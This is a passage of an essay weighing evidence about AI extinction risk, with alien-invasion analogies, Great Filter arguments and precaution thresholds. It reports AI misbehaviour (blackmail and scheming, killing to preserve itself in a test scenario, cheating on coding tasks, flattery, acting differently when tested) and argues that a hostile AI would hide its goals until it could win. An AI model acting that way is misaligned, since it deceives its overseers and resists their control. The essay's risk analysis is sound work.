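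Barnett and colleagues object that anyone could use this reasoning to explain away good behaviour. For example, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody. Many motives could lead someone to share food, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

The comparison works for cookies largely because people have shared them countless times and almost never poisoned anyone, so poisoning starts with a tiny probability. Nobody has a similar record for AI systems that could overpower humanity. Another difference is that a poisoner could succeed today, whereas no known AI model could survive without people or take over from them, as S.K. points out in a line-by-line reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong. A model with hostile goals would have gained nothing by attacking, so we would expect it to behave well whether or not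 its goals were hostile.

A commenter on the essay adds that an argument can be worth taking seriously before anyone has run an experiment. If people can describe how a capable model might behave well in training and differently afterwards, that is a reason to worry about later models, even if present ones can't do it. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts only experimental evidence. But it shows that the danger is possible, and concluding that everyone *will* die would take a much stronger argument.

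Yudkowsky and Soares don't treat all behaviour by current models as uninformative. In an online appendix to the book, they list six kinds of misbehaviour that they say look just like what their theory predicts:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming
- several models choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic made up
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on programming tasks
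- Grok making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler"
- ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update
- chatbots driving users to delusion, psychosis and suicide

If these cases are evidence for the theory, then models that don't behave this way must be evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably say that good behaviour counts for only a little, because companies train for it. Under the rule about expected evidence, bad behaviour can raise their confidence in the theory a lot while good behaviour lowers it only slightly, but they must count both.

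The rule also applies to their critics Barnett and colleagues, who treat friendly behaviour as evidence of safety and so have to count blackmail and cheating as evidence of danger. They answer that such behaviour is rare, and that it is human rather than alien, since people also cheat, flatter and hate. That is a reasonable objection to the claim that AI has alien goals, although S.K. offers GPT-4o's strange fixation on spirals as a counterexample. It is less reassuring about danger because, as another commenter on the essay notes, a superintelligent human with selfish goals would also be a serious threat. S.K. also points out that Grok's behaviour followed an instruction from an employee of xAI, its maker, not to avoid politically incorrect claims, so nobody had to attack the system to produce it.

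It is also misleading to call only the pessimistic view unfalsifiable. Good behaviour by today's weaker models fits both the hopeful view and the view that AI will turn on people only when it can win, just as the chicken's breakfasts fit both a farmer who will keep it and one who will kill it. If that makes the pessimistic view untestable for now, the optimistic view is equally untestable against the pessimistic one.

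The two sides therefore have to argue about how likely a hidden danger was in the first place. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, whose culture usually has a predictable effect on their values. A commenter answers that training adjusts those connections through a fairly simple scoring rule, so developers have much less control than the comparison with a child suggests. Both comparisons bear on how likely a hidden danger was, but neither settles it.

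Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI that could. Barnett and colleagues expect gradual progress, with a long period between these two stages, and this is their best point. They compare AI in that period to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world.

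If they are right, AI systems will have growing opportunities to do serious harm well before any of them could defeat humanity. Some hostile systems should then act too early or attempt something smaller, and people would notice. The danger would leave no signs only if every hostile system waited, as every saboteur had to in Warren's plot. Good behaviour throughout that period would therefore count against most kinds of hostile AI, but hardly at all against systems that would wait until they were sure of winning.

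### What a clean safety test shows

Developers test their models before release, partly by giving them requests that might provoke harmful behaviour. Suppose a model gets 1,000 such requests and never fails. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 30,000 failures in ten million similar uses. To lower that upper limit to one expected failure, developers would need about 30 million trials with no failures.

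*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from a test that finds no failures, by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model's answers vary by chance, so it might refuse the same request 999 times and comply once. The paper uses the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate this probability by repeating the request many times, or sometimes calculate it from the probabilities the model gives each possible next word.

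Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. As the number of requests grows, the worst of them tends to get worse, and Jones and colleagues found that it does so in a regular way. If *p* is the elicitation probability of the worst request, then −log *p* shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The figures in this table are invented to show how the forecast works:

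| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one produces harm | −log₁₀ *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 | 2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 | 1.78 |

In this example, −log₁₀ *p* falls by a third at each step. A tester who saw only that all 1,000 requests produced harmless answers would not know that a much worse request was likely to turn up among 100,000.

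The researchers convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores. They expect a line because of extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples.

They tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using 100,000 computer-written requests for each. They forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 from samples of 100 to 1,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000.

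For comparison, they tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their own method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. But some of their forecasts were badly wrong. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the error was a factor of about 50, although most of the probabilities involved were tiny.

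Jones and colleagues also gave a model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and varied the instructions that told it what kind of assistant to be. Their forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The average error was 14 points on questions where no test instruction had made the bad option the more likely choice. Developers would most need forecasts for these questions. Jones and colleagues caution that a model may act differently in more open-ended situations than its answers suggest.

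Even if no single request is very dangerous, the total risk can be high. If each of a million requests has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

The study tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as the researchers had sampled. Forecasting ten million uses from 1,000 tests would mean extrapolating by a factor of 10,000. The test requests and the later ones also came from the same source, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their methods when one fails.

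The method can't detect a failure that depends on something missing from the tests. If a model would misbehave only when it had a real chance of escaping human control, ordinary requests might not bring it any closer to misbehaving. In that case, testing more of them would produce no near misses to extrapolate from. Recent models also recognise more often that they are being tested, and they may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, which makes a clean result even weaker evidence.

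## Comparing alien visitors with advanced AI

Sceptics often compare fears of advanced AI with fears of alien visitors, although developers can at least test the AI systems they have and no aliens are available to test. In 2023 a group of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hodan Omaar replied the same week, in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous*, that by this logic governments should also prepare for an alien invasion.

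### Omaar's argument

Omaar doesn't try to prove the predictions false. She grants that this is hard to do with a claim about the future, because something can be possible without being probable. Instead she asks whether the reasoning would make sense on another subject. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. The case for preparing for an AI catastrophe rests on plausibility and expert worry. Nobody has a superintelligent AI to show, so the people who fear one point to fast progress and to ways that a future system might harm us.
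2. The case for preparing for an alien invasion has the same kind of support. There are billions of galaxies, astronomers have found thousands of planets around other stars, and Stephen Hawking warned that advanced aliens might go looking for planets to conquer.
3. Governments are right not to prepare for an invasion. They haven't stopped exploring space or restricted better spacecraft, and they don't plan for aliens as they plan for pandemics.
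4. Dangers with the same support deserve the same treatment.
5. So governments should not slow down AI because of these fears.

Omaar leaves the fourth premise unstated. Her argument works best against the rule that governments should give priority to any danger that is plausible and that eminent people fear. That rule would commit governments to building defences against aliens. Anyone who cites only the signatures on the statement is relying on that rule, and Omaar has a good answer to them. But her conclusion about AI follows only if there is no other reason to take the danger seriously.

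The comparison can also be used to argue for preparation. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2023) calls the possibility that an alien AI threatens humanity "neglected". Someone who agreed with Omaar that the two cases are alike, and with Naudé about aliens, would conclude that we should prepare for both. Whether the comparison counts against preparing for advanced AI therefore depends largely on why governments are right to ignore an alien invasion.

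In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor also ask what you would do if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth in the next ten years. You would ask to see their evidence. Later they imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. You still wouldn't believe it, because someone can be good at predicting elections without knowing anything about aliens.

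They argue that a probability is only as credible as the reasoning behind it, and they have examined the reasoning behind the published ones. They found that forecasters in the 2022 tournament mostly speculated as anyone might. The forecasters suggested that an AI might persuade the people who run critical systems to hand over control, might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet so that computers run better, or might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

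That is a fair complaint about the forecasts, but the alien example is persuasive largely because a landing seemed so unlikely to begin with. Suppose a forecaster is 100 times as likely to announce an event when it is coming as when it isn't. The announcement should raise a one in a million chance of a landing to only about one in 10,000, but it should raise a 1% chance of some other event to about 50%. You could trust the forecaster equally in both cases and still ignore only the first announcement. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody has justified a 1% starting figure for AI, so the question is what evidence supports a higher starting figure for AI than for aliens.

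### Where the two cases differ

Omaar's invasion would happen in the future, so it is a fairer comparison with AI than visitors who are supposedly here already. Like the bear that will come in February, a future invasion or AI catastrophe need not have left any trace yet.

Humanity's long survival is evidence against an alien invasion. It suggests that the risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, and this limit also covers hostile aliens, since if they are a danger, they are an old one. The limit could stop applying if we had recently made ourselves easier to find. Mark Bailey, who thinks AI may have destroyed other civilisations, advises in Futurism's *Filter This* against signalling our existence to any alien AI that might be listening. But our radio signals have been travelling for little more than a century and have reached only the nearest stars. The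 limit doesn't cover advanced AI, because AI is a new danger.

The two risks also differ in their precursors. Omaar lists the discovery of planets around other stars as support for the alien threat, but those planets are evidence that aliens could live somewhere, and only very weak evidence that any are on their way. A precursor of an invasion would be something like a large object slowing down as it entered the Solar System, which nobody has seen.

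With AI, by contrast, the precursors keep growing. METR's time horizons are one example, and a more vivid one comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, matters because it helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and that Claude had failed but had produced a new result on a related problem in the attempt. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

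On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a short list of famous problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. The August report correctly described a failed attempt, but it was out of date in three months.

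Another difference is that nobody on Earth is making aliens, while several very rich companies are trying to build AI that can do most human work. They may fail, as alchemists did for centuries, but something is more likely to arrive if skilled people are working on it and have visible partial results than if nobody is working on it. Omaar's remark about spacecraft doesn't account for this. Building better spacecraft hardly changes the chance of an alien invasion, but building better AI is how a dangerous AI would come about.

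People are building AI deliberately, which also gives the sceptics an argument. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that companies try to make AI reliable and controllable as an ordinary part of making a good product. Nobody is doing the same for alien visitors. So although building AI makes its arrival more likely, it may also make harm less likely once AI arrives.

The lack of direct evidence is probably not the only reason governments don't prepare for an alien invasion. If astronomers confirmed that a civilisation lives 5,000 light years away, governments would have direct evidence of aliens, but few would build defences. They would have no reason to think anyone was coming, and little hope of stopping anyone who could cross that distance.

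### Russell's message

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a warning from aliens in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In Will Henshall's retelling in a TIME profile, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." The aliens get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

Nobody in this story has seen an alien or been harmed by one, and the aliens haven't revealed what they want, just as the crew of Alexander's starship hadn't. It would still be foolish to ignore them. If one email would be enough to make us prepare, then all we lack now is a reason to think that aliens are coming, and direct evidence of harm matters much less than Omaar's argument suggests.

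However, the aliens in the story know their own travel plans, and sceptics about AI dispute that companies know as much about when superintelligence will arrive. A company that announces superintelligence within a few years may fail to build it, and it gains from investors who believe the announcement whether or not it comes true. Its announcement is therefore weaker evidence than the aliens' email.

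Russell expected advanced AI to arrive later than his aliens. Robin Hanson's review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, quotes Russell's timeline of "say eighty years", which Russell considered more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. But he added that a single conceptual breakthrough could bring superintelligent AI quite suddenly. By 2023 he thought it had become much more likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. He was encouraged, though, that more than 30,000 people had signed a letter that March calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and he told Henshall that "humanity returned to the office" at the end of that month.

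### Three claims about AI

Russell's aliens announce that they will arrive, but not what they will do. With AI, it helps to separate three claims because the evidence for each is very different.

The first is that AI of great ability exists. The evidence for this is direct, and there is a lot of it from the last three months alone:

- In October 2026, OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once.
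- The proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs.
- On 4 December, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes. The result is that a space can have the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere and still differ from it in its smooth structure. A Lean proof confirms one such space.

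Anyone who still says there is "no evidence" of powerful AI is mistaken if they mean it literally. Equivalent evidence of alien visitors would be a working spacecraft that engineers could take apart.

The second claim is that AI will eventually surpass people at nearly everything. No such AI exists yet, so the evidence is indirect, and people interpret it differently. Williams quotes Yudkowsky, who called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared its proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams also gives the opposite interpretation, that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

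The two readings imply different likelihood ratios. Suppose you began with even odds that AI would exceed people in nearly everything within 15 years. If you thought a proof by now had a 30% chance if that was true and a 10% chance if it wasn't, the proof should raise your confidence to 75%. If you thought mathematics was largely a separate skill, you might have put the second figure at 25% instead, and the proof should raise your confidence only to about 55%.

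The evidence for this second claim also matters to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. When they wrote, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they agreed with this forecast, they would want a safe transition to AGI to be a global priority. They did not agree with it because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought good exam results showed little about whether AI could do real jobs. Their objection has less force when AI solves mathematics problems that no human had solved, but nobody has shown that AI has the same ability across ordinary work.

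The third claim is that AI of this kind would cause a catastrophe. All the evidence for it is indirect, consisting of arguments about how training shapes a model's goals and misbehaviour by weaker models. Barnett and colleagues complain that nearly every chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and that one of its three parts is entirely about a fictional AI named Sable. A story like Sable's can persuade readers that a catastrophe is possible, but it gives them no way to tell whether the chance is 50% or one in 50,000.

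The Riemann proof is a small piece of evidence for the sceptics on this point. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the Solar System into computing hardware to do it. Claude helped to prove it and nothing of the kind happened, so finding a proof did not require an uncontrollable AI. But Claude, unlike Bostrom's AI, cannot take over the Solar System, so its good behaviour is only weak evidence about an AI that could.

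Better evidence for the second claim can raise your estimate of the total risk without supporting the third. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe if AI comes to exceed people in nearly everything. If recent results raise your estimate of the chance that it will from 40% to 80%, your estimate of the total risk doubles from 2% to 4%. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe in that case at 0.1% can accept every new result and still think the danger is small, because the same update raises their estimate only from 0.04% to 0.08%.

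| | Alien invasion | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Does anything like it exist? | Nobody has confirmed any alien life | Very capable AI exists, but none that exceeds people in nearly everything |
| Is it coming? | No sign of an approach, and a long record without an invasion | Fast-growing precursors, and companies trying to build it |
| Would it do great harm? | Argument only | Argument, and some misbehaviour by weaker models |

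Omaar's comparison fails mainly in the second row of this table. In the third row, the two cases are fairly similar, and her complaint still holds because a plausible story and a list of worried experts do not show that advanced AI would probably be catastrophic. She overstates the point when she writes that the signatories gave no explanation of how AI could cause a catastrophe, since she has just described two of their explanations, in which an AI destroys humanity to pursue its own goals or outcompetes people for land and energy.

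### From an empty sky to safe AI

The absence of aliens has also been used as evidence about AI. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, assumes that humanity is nothing special, so if AI can take over Earth and keep growing, the same should have happened on countless other planets. Such an AI would eventually use so much energy that astronomers would notice, perhaps because a star suddenly dimmed or vanished. Astronomers have seen no such thing, so the author concludes that something probably stops the growth first.

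The author estimates that human energy use has grown about ten-million-fold so far, and that it would have to grow by a further factor of between a thousand and ten trillion before anyone could see its effects from other stars. The author expects growth to reach a limit before then, which might be self-destruction. So the author still worries about the Great Filter, which is whatever prevents nearly all matter in the universe from ever becoming a civilisation that spreads through space, but sees no good reason to worry about AI in particular.

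A commenter objects that we also see no civilisations that *survived* their AI. The commenter argues that these should have spread too, and asks why their absence isn't evidence that nobody survives.

A likelihood ratio makes the objection precise. Suppose that *N* other civilisations have built advanced AI, and compare the view that it destroyed all of them with the view that they all survived. Let *v* be the chance that we would have noticed any one destructive AI, and *w* the chance that we would have noticed any one surviving civilisation. If the chances are independent, we would see nothing with probability (1 − *v*)^*N* on the first view and (1 − *w*)^*N* on the second. The likelihood ratio for destruction is therefore

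[(1 − *v*) / (1 − *w*)]^*N*

If *v* and *w* are equal, the ratio is 1 however many civilisations there were. With five civilisations, it works out like this:

| Chance of noticing a destructive AI | Chance of noticing survivors | What an empty sky favours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | Survival, by about 19 to 1 |
| 50% | 50% | Neither |
| 10% | 50% | Destruction, by about 19 to 1 |

The absence of visible alien activity is reassuring about AI only if a destructive AI would be easier to see than a civilisation that kept control of its AI. Such a civilisation would have equally powerful machines and might want just as much energy, although it might leave some stars alone while a destructive AI with a single goal might use up everything it could reach. Some destructive AIs might also be less visible than the civilisation, for example if they had goals that they could satisfy on one planet.

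Even a large difference in visibility would matter much less than the table suggests, because *N* may be zero. If there were no other civilisations, the sky would be empty on either view. In the first row, if you thought five other civilisations and none were equally likely, the ratio in favour of survival would drop from 19:1 to about 1.5:1. The empty sky would have a larger effect on your belief that anyone else is there, raising the chance that we are alone from 50% to 76%.

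In the comments, the author resists this conclusion on the ground that being alone would make us "pretty unique", which would itself need explaining. That is true, but the assumption that we are typical was only a starting point, and an empty sky is evidence against it. The author's other replies are mostly about whether a destructive AI would be visible at all:

- An AI might wipe out its makers and then disappear before it reached other stars, but the author thinks the window for this is narrow.
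- Another commenter suggests that we may be like squirrels who assume that a superintelligence would hoard nuts. The author agrees that this is quite possible.
- The same commenter notes that the best catalogue of stars covers about 1% of the Milky Way, and that astronomers have checked only a small fraction of those for a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that would capture a star's light. The author answers that such a shell would still give off nearly as much energy as the star, mostly as heat, but admits to not having checked the recent research.
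- Something might reliably stop civilisations before they become visible. The author accepts this and calls it a worry, but sees no sign that a superintelligent AI would behave in such an "oddly specific" way.

These are reasonable answers to whether we would see a destructive AI. But none of them gives a reason to think we would see one more easily than we would see survivors, and the argument needs such a reason.

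### What the silence can rule out

*Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis, 2015) gives an older and more careful version of the argument. It takes up Hanson's remark that whatever silences civilisations can't be a hostile superintelligence, "because that should be visible". An AI that killed its makers and then spread through space would itself be a kind of visible, expanding civilisation, so it can't explain why we see nothing.

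Lewis concludes that the more you think AI is the main threat, the more you should think that the Great Filter is behind us and that few civilisations ever get as far as ours. He also recognises that the risk from AI could still be high. If a planet had one chance in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life had only one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligent AI, we would see no alien civilisations, yet the danger to us would be 90%.

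He does think the silence should reduce AI's share of the total risk, but that share can fall without the risk from AI falling. Suppose you put the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from everything else at 10%. If you take the silence as evidence of some unknown danger ahead and raise the second figure to 30%, AI's share drops from a half to a quarter, even though you still put the risk from AI at 10%.

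A commenter on an earlier version of the essay, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, proposes that we see no sign of AIs because they expand at almost the speed of light. If one started on the far side of the Galaxy, 100,000 light years away, and spread at 99.9% of light speed, it would reach Earth only about 100 years after the first sign of it did. Another commenter replies that if such expansions were common, they would have taken most planets long ago, and most civilisations that saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do. This argument, which resembles Tegmark and Bostrom's about vacuum decay, gives some evidence that fast expansion is rare. But it applies equally to hostile AIs and to civilisations with obedient ones, so it doesn't tell us which outcome to expect.

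### Garrett's short-lived civilisations

The astronomer Michael Garrett draws the opposite lesson from the same silence. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he proposes that AI ends most civilisations before they can settle other planets. AI improves quickly because it depends mostly on computing and information, whereas space travel is limited by energy and materials. A civilisation is therefore likely to face superintelligent AI while it still lives on one planet.

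He estimates that civilisations which transmit radio signals last only 100 to 200 years. To work out how many there should be at any time, he uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which suitable planets form by the fraction that produce a technical civilisation and by how long each civilisation lasts. About 0.1 suitable planets form in the Galaxy each year. If a tenth of those produce a technical civilisation, which Garrett calls a highly optimistic figure, and each lasts *L* years, the number is

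*N* = 0.1 × 0.1 × *L* = 0.01*L*

If civilisations last 100 to 200 years, the Galaxy would contain one or two of them, so it is no surprise that radio searches have found none.

The result is consistent with radio silence, but so are many others. Garrett notes that biologists often put the fraction of planets that produce a technical civilisation many orders of magnitude below a tenth. If it were one in a billion, the expected number of civilisations in the Galaxy would be only 0.1, even if each lasted a billion years. A short lifetime also need not be caused by AI, since nuclear war or an engineered disease would produce the same number. Radio silence therefore gives no particular support to AI as the cause over these other explanations.

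Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilisation, and the silence fits the first much better than the second. In the first, rival groups use AI as a weapon, and decisions made at machine speed turn a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys people and machines together, leaving nothing to spread. In the second, a superintelligent AI gets rid of its makers, for example with an engineered virus. But such an AI could travel between stars more easily than people could, and Garrett writes that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy. For the second to explain the silence, the AI would also have to perish or stay at home nearly every time. Hart raised the same difficulty about aliens who prefer contemplation to travel.

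In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that once civilisations have AI that can run industry in space, expansion takes so few resources and is so useful that at least some will expand. He calculates that sending a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, and that probes at this speed could cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years. He infers that no old, stable civilisation close enough to have reached us has developed such AI, and that whatever stops civilisations must therefore usually act before they develop it.

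Ivliev also expects that successful expansion would be quiet, with small probes instead of shells around stars. This weakens his inference from the absence of alien machines, which he says is informative whether expansion is loud or quiet. People have hardly searched the asteroid belt, even for probes much larger than the ones he describes, so advanced civilisations as quiet as he predicts could have sent probes here without our knowing.

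A discovery could change this. Bailey, quoted by Futurism, says that finding an artificial intelligence in space with no sign of the biological species that made it "would certainly move the needle". By the rule that Warren broke, not finding one must then be evidence the other way. That evidence is very weak, because there was almost no chance that any search so far would have found such an AI and that astronomers could then have told what had happened to its makers.

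## Acting on a risk without direct evidence

You can be almost sure that no bear lives near your cabin and still be right to put a bolt on the door. Your belief about the bear should depend on the evidence, but whether to add the bolt also depends on how much you could lose and how much the bolt costs.

### A threshold for action

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a bear lives nearby, and that if it does, it will break in this winter and do $10,000 of damage. A $10 bolt would certainly keep it out. Call the probability of the loss *p*, the size of the loss *L*, and the cost of the precaution *C*. Without the bolt you lose *pL* on average, and with it you lose *C* for certain. A precaution that fully prevents a loss is therefore worth taking when

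*p* > *C*/*L*

For the bolt, this threshold is 10/10,000, or 0.1%.

Now suppose you search the woods and find no signs of a bear. If there were a bear, the search would have had a 90% chance of finding signs of it. By the null-result formula, the probability of a bear falls from 10% to 1.1%. You should be about 99% sure that there is no bear, but the bolt is still worth buying because 1.1% is eleven times the threshold. A second independent search of the same quality that also found nothing would lower the probability to 0.11%, which still just justifies the bolt. A third would lower it to about 0.01%, and the bolt would no longer be worth $10.

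If the only protection on sale were a $5,000 steel door, the threshold would be 50%, and the door wouldn't be worth buying even before you search. Anyone who says "there is no evidence of a bear, so we don't need a bolt" or "there might be a bear, so we need a steel door" has left out the costs.

### Precautions that fail or do harm

Few precautions work perfectly, and some are dangerous themselves. If a precaution removes only a share *e* of the risk and does harm worth *H* on average, the threshold becomes

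*p* > (*C* + *H*)/(*eL*)

Suppose the bolt stops only half of all bears and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trapping someone in a fire, an outcome you count as a loss of $100,000. Then *H* is $100 and the threshold rises to 110/5,000, or 2.2%. Your careful search now changes the decision, because the bolt is worth buying at 10% but not at 1.1%. In the swine flu programme of 1976, *H* included the deaths caused by the vaccine.

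If a precaution makes the danger worse, *e* is negative and the precaution isn't justified, however probable the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it.

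### Catastrophes that anyone can imagine

The probability needed to justify acting on a risk becomes tiny when the potential loss is enormous. If you value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, human extinction is a loss of $8 quadrillion. An $8 billion programme that fully prevented it would be worth paying for if the probability of extinction were at least one in a million. Anyone can invent a catastrophe and claim that it is at least that likely, and nobody can search enough to prove them wrong. Counting all the people who might ever be born lowers the threshold further. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero would justify any expense.

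Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything you might give up. They add that finite stakes can create the same problem. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development, so a government that acts on a poorly founded estimate of 1% could make a very large mistake.

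One answer is that a danger shouldn't receive funding just because it passes the threshold. Governments have limited budgets, so they have to compare how much harm each precaution would prevent for its cost. An invented catastrophe with a one in a million chance may pass the threshold when considered alone and still rank far below pandemics. Estimates of very small probabilities are also the least reliable. If the case for a precaution depends on a one in a billion chance, the precaution may be just as likely to cause a disaster in some way nobody has thought of.

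The usual argument for taking AI seriously does not depend on such tiny probabilities. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a minimal version. It argues that superintelligent AI is only a matter of time, that a reasonable person should give at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. It concludes that a credible risk of this kind calls for urgent research and precautions, but leaves open which ones.

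The 1% in this argument is the chance that superintelligent AI arrives, not the chance that it kills everyone. If you thought there was a 10% chance that it would kill everyone, the risk of extinction over those five years would be 0.1%. That is still a thousand times the threshold for the $8 billion programme, if the programme would work. If it would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 0.1% and you would have no clear reason to pay for the programme.

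A commenter who rejects the post's conclusion argues roughly that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet, and that companies, universities and governments already spend a great deal on the problem. Both points suggest that *e* is small for further spending. The commenter also says there is little or no evidence that superintelligence is near, which is harder to maintain now that AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. But better evidence about *p* does not resolve the doubt about *e*, so someone who wants to fund safety research has to show that research on present models will help with later ones.

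Another commenter asks whether the stakes also require us to give Hinduism a 1% chance of being true, since far more professors and scientists believe in it than in the early arrival of human-level AI. A third replies that supernatural claims conflict with known physics, while human-level AI does not, and that several of the world's largest companies are trying to build it. This is a better way to compare the two claims than counting believers. A danger belongs above the threshold only if there are specific reasons to expect it, and the size of the imagined loss is not a reason to expect it.

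### Hansson's tests for mere possibilities

Sometimes people have no usable probabilities and argue only about what could happen. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, studied this reasoning in the debate over nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small devices. In what he calls a "mere possibility argument", someone concludes that we should avoid an action because it *can* lead to something bad, or take it because it can lead to something good.

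The mere possibility of harm is sometimes a good enough reason not to do something. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol and puts it to his head for fun. "Don't pull the trigger, it could be loaded" is reason enough to stop, even if nobody has any reason to think it is loaded, because the visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down. The same kind of argument is much less persuasive against tiny devices that deliver drugs inside the body. They might turn out to be poisonous years later, but they might also cure diseases that present treatments can't.

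Hansson points out that people can make an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost anything you do could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. People therefore tend to consider only the possibilities that someone has already mentioned, or only those that support what they already think. Hansson proposes two tests to correct this.

One way to test an argument about a speculative risk is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. For example, critics feared that nanotechnology would produce insect-sized flying robots for military attacks. But such robots could also gather intelligence, which might prevent wars by letting each side know what the other was doing. If the two effects are equally plausible and important, the original argument fails, although this alone gives no reason to build the robots.

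A second test is whether the bad effect would be just as plausible without the action. Some people opposed nanotechnology because it could widen the gap between rich and poor. Almost any useful new technology could do that, including whatever researchers would develop instead, so this is not a reason to reject nanotechnology in particular.

Many worries about aliens fail the first test. One example is the argument that we should stop sending signals into space because hostile aliens could hear them. Friendly aliens could also hear them and help us, and nobody knows which is more likely. The argument needs some reason to think that harm is more likely than help, or that the harm would be greater than the benefit.

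The opposite possibility for AI is that it will prevent some other catastrophe, such as a pandemic. This would cancel out the risk only if the two possibilities were equally plausible and equally important. Hansson designed his tests for cases where people can't tell possibilities apart, and he says the tests should not override information about which is more probable. If you thought there was a 1% chance that AI would destroy humanity and a 0.2% chance that it would save humanity from something else, a net risk of 0.8% would remain.

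The second test matters more for AI policy. If one country stopped developing AI and others soon built the same systems, a catastrophe might be almost as likely as before. That would defeat the argument for a unilateral stop, but not the argument for an agreement that every country followed.

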